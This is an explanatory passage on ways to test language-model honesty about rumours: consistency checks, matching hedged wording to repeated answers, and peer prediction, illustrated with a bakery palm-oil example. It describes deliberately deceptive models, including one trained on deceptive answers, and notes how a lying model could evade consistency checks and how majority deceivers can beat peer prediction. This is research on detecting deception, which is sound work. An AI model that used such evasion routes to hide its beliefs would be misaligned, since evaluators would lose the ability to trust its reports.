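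A contradiction alone doesn't show that a model lied. It probably more often shows that the model had no single belief to report and made up a new estimate each time. The lack of a belief also undermines every other test of the model's honesty on that claim. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could expose lies, assuming that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. That assumption is doubtful when the check only compares a claim with its negation, because a liar can subtract its first answer from 100. It is more plausible with many linked questions. A model that hides its belief in the switch must also adjust its answers about whether the factory bought palm oil and whether the label will change, and it must do so in separate conversations without a record of its earlier answers.

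Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model's answers are right. A model that assigns 5% to the switch and 95% against it is as consistent as one that assigns 70% and 30%, and a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check every time. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no errors does not mean there are none. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to pass many different checks at once without a consistent picture of the world.

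Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the negation check alone, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.67, which makes that check a poor guide by itself. The researchers acknowledge that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

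Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts does not reliably make them more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues had an untrained language model reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, which removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. When they instead trained a model to read the reasoning behind each related forecast before adjusting it, the negation error fell by 89% and the Brier score improved by 9%. Training can also make a model follow one rule better and another worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75% after a small model was trained to forecast, while negation violations rose by 46%.

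These checks are especially useful for unsettled claims because they work before the answers are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them on questions that will resolve in 2028, and anyone can score a model on them now.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

A model can also be dishonest about how sure it is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, test for this without checking whether the answer is right. A second model reads the answer and estimates its *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the statement judging only by its wording. The researchers then ask the same question 20 more times. The model's *confidence* is the share of those answers that do not contradict the first one. The score is

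$$1-|\text{decisiveness}-\text{confidence}|.$$

Suppose a model states flatly that the bakery switched to palm oil, and 14 of 20 further answers agree. The model's confidence is therefore 70%, but its answer expressed 100%, so the answer scores 0.7. "It probably switched" would score close to 1.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues give every level of confidence equal weight in the average score, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. On two sets of factual questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 when they had no instructions about uncertainty, because they hardly ever hedged. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised scores a little, to at most 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. The models still often hedged on answers they gave every time and sounded certain about answers that changed when the question was repeated.

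Progress since then seems slow. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains models on their own answers with suitable hedges added, and reports that this improves the match without changing which answers they give. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to each step of a model's written reasoning, which could help locate where a doubt disappears before the final answer.

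The method can mark down an ideal answer about a rumour. A model that believes the switch is 70% likely might reply "It probably switched" all 20 times. No reply contradicts another, so the method measures the model's confidence as 100%. The wording suggests 70%, so the model scores 0.7 for supposedly hedging too much. Variation between answers is a sensible sign of doubt when a model half remembers a birth date, but a less reliable one when the model has weighed thin evidence and reaches the same tentative conclusion every time.

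Yona and colleagues tested only questions with one clear answer, but they point out that other measures of confidence can be used in the same formula. For rumours, an evaluator could use the probability that the model gives in a separate conversation. This would catch a model that gives one user the answer "70%" and another "definitely", but not one that is fully confident in a claim from a forged post, because a flat assertion then accurately reports its confidence.

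### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The fourth method, *peer prediction*, needs several models. Miller and colleagues proposed it in economics in 2005 as a way to get honest reports when nobody can check them. It scores an answer by how much it helps predict what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

One model, the *source*, answers a question, and so does another, the *target*. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source earns

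$$\ln P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that the target will say the bakery switched, then raises this to 80% after reading the source's answer. The source earns $\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ if the target says the bakery switched and loses 0.92 if it says the opposite. Each model takes every role except the expert's in turn, and the scores are averaged.

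The reasoning is that honest answers all reflect the same world, so each should help to predict the others, while an invented answer should make those predictions worse. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same expectations about how answers are related, no model gains by lying while the rest are honest. If the models' expectations differ, the result still holds approximately, provided the pool of models is large and varied. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists two weaknesses of the original scheme: it fails if the participants' private information is unrelated, and uninformative answers from everyone can be rewarded as highly as honest ones.

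In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and withheld the correct answers from the scoring. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy even though the expert model was about 60 times smaller.

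A weak expert can even be an advantage. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and has to rely on the witness, so it matters more whether the witness is honest.

However, the results varied by model pairing and by subject. In one pairing of models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of the questions, and in another on only 44%. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A rumour about biscuits is closer to general knowledge than to mathematics, so these figures count against using the method on rumours.

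### When every model has read the same post

Peer prediction also has trouble when most of the models have read the same false source. Suppose a rival forged the post about the palm oil. Four models have read it and answer that the bakery switched. A fifth has read the delivery records and answers that it did not. The expert gives each answer 50% at first and raises whichever one it reads to 80%. When each model is scored against the other four, the models that repeat the forgery average +0.12 each, and the one that checked the records averages −0.92.

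Qiu and colleagues observed something similar with deliberate deception. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, the method penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deceivers once they made up half the group. They reply that peer prediction does more than reward the majority view. It still worked with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and with a much smaller expert it often favoured honesty even when most participants were deceptive. They also argue that a better-informed source can help the expert predict others' mistakes. In this example, the fifth model could explain that a forged post is circulating and that most models will have believed it. That explanation may well keep a long answer from losing, but a bare "false" would still lose.

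The other three methods would not detect a problem here either. If the four models fully believe the post, they give the same answer with and without pressure, their probabilities add up to 100%, and their confident wording matches 20 identical answers. These results correctly show that the models are honest, but four honest answers should not be counted as four pieces of evidence, just as web pages that copy one another should not be counted separately.

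When several models agree about a rumour after reading the same post, an evaluator can test whether the agreement came from the post by withholding it from some of the models, or by asking all of them again without it. If their estimates that the rumour is true fall from 95% to 10%, the agreement came from the post. Giving each model different documents also helps, because any remaining agreement then has more than one origin. None of these methods removes errors that models share because they learned from much of the same web text. This problem is easier to handle with a new rumour than an old one, because if a post was written after every model's training cutoff, the models can learn of it only from what they read during the test.
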